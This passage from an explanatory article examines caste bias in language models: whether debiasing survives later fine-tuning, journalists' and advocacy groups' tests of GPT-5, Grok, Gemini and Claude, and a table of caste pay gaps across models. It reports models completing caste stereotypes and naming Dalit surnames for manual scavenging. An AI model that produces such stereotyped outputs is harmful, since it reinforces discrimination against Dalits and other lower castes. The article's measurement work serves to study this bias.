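where *c* is the ordinary copy's bias, *d* is the debiased copy's bias, and 0 and 1 mark the scores before and after the further training. If the scores are 0.60 and 0.20 before, and 0.55 and 0.45 after, the debiased copy has kept 0.10 / 0.40, or 25%, of its advantage.

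*Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness* (2024) attributes the relearning to forgetting, the second of the two ways above. In one of its tests, a model debiased with a method called MABEL ended up more biased after fine-tuning than a model that had never been debiased. The paper's own method, ProSocialTuning, is meant to limit relearning during the later training, and it had the lowest bias in all but one of the comparisons. Relying on such a method for caste would be difficult, because every company that adapts a model would have to take part in debiasing it.

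More recent work is slightly more encouraging. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025), which introduced BiasUnlearn, reports that its debiasing carries over between variants of a model, and concludes that biases become entrenched in pretraining and persist through fine-tuning. If that is right, ordinary fine-tuning neither adds nor removes much of the underlying bias, and one correction might work for a whole family of models. But the transfer result doesn't show that a correction survives further training. The best evidence that a change can last comes from the Anthropic experiments, which didn't concern social bias, where the benefit of training on documents and stories survived later reinforcement learning.

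An experiment on caste could train one copy of a debiased model on neutral material, such as computer code, and another on hiring records that favour upper castes. If the bias came back after training on code, the debiasing had probably only suppressed it. If it came back only after training on the hiring records, the model might have learned it afresh. Counting the records needed would help to distinguish these cases, since a model that ranked castes again after a few dozen records had probably never lost the bias.

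### From one version to the next

If a developer pretrains a new model for the next version, its weights contain none of the old corrections, and the developer has to repeat the debiasing. Users can't tell from the model's name whether the developer has done so.

In October 2025 *MIT Technology Review* published tests of OpenAI's models in "OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias." The journalists asked GPT-5 to complete 105 sentences with "Brahmin" or "Dalit", and it chose the stereotype in 80 of them. The older GPT-4o had declined to complete many of the most insulting sentences, while GPT-5 usually completed them. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate also says GPT-5 often chose "Dalit" for a sewage cleaner and overwhelmingly chose "Brahmin" for someone clever.

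This looks like suppression that was lost when the model was upgraded. It doesn't show that GPT-5 has stronger caste associations than GPT-4o, because we can't see what GPT-4o would have answered if it hadn't refused. The choice for sewage cleaning may also reflect who does that work in India, but that doesn't explain the choice for "clever".

In the same month, OpenAI's researchers reported that GPT-5 showed 30% less political bias than earlier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). A new version can evidently improve on one bias while getting worse on another. A plausible explanation is that OpenAI measured political bias but not caste bias, though it may have tested caste privately.

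Tests of newer models have not shown that the problem is gone. In July 2026 the Center for the Study of Organized Hate asked Grok, Gemini and Claude to name the most intelligent engineer in an office and the head of a research lab. All three gave surnames typical of dominant castes. Asked who does manual scavenging, Grok answered "Ramesh Valmiki", Gemini "Kabir Verma" and Claude "Ramesh Kumar". None of them objected to the question. Only the surname Valmiki clearly signals a Dalit, since several castes share Verma and Kumar. The Center doesn't specify the model versions or how often it repeated each prompt, so its results can't show how often the models give such answers.

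Nair and colleagues' pay tests are the best evidence on recent models. The table shows the average gap between people of different named castes, and how consistent the order of the castes was. Chance alone would give an average consistency below 0.06. An asterisk marks values that are not statistically significant.

| Model | Gap, English | Consistency, English | Gap, Hinglish | Consistency, Hinglish |
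|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.1% | 0.20 | 8.4% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.5% | 0.27 | 11.4% | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.4% | 0.15 | 19.3% | 0.15 |
| Sarvam 105B | 38.3% | 0.09* | 35.6% | 0.08* |

Three of these four models therefore had a detectable caste order, while Sarvam's model mostly produced noise. That order is not necessarily the traditional one. When Nair and colleagues compared selected pairs of groups, including Brahmins and Dalits, they found the clearest and most stable differences for disability and for city versus village.

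They also asked the models to answer the salary questions fairly and without bias. Across all the identities they tested, the average gap narrowed for seven of nine models in English and eight in Hinglish. Sarvam's gap fell from 46.8% to 34.9% in English, but the gap for GLM 5.1, a Chinese model, widened in both languages. A company that switches models can't assume the same instruction will still help, so it would have to run the caste tests again each time.
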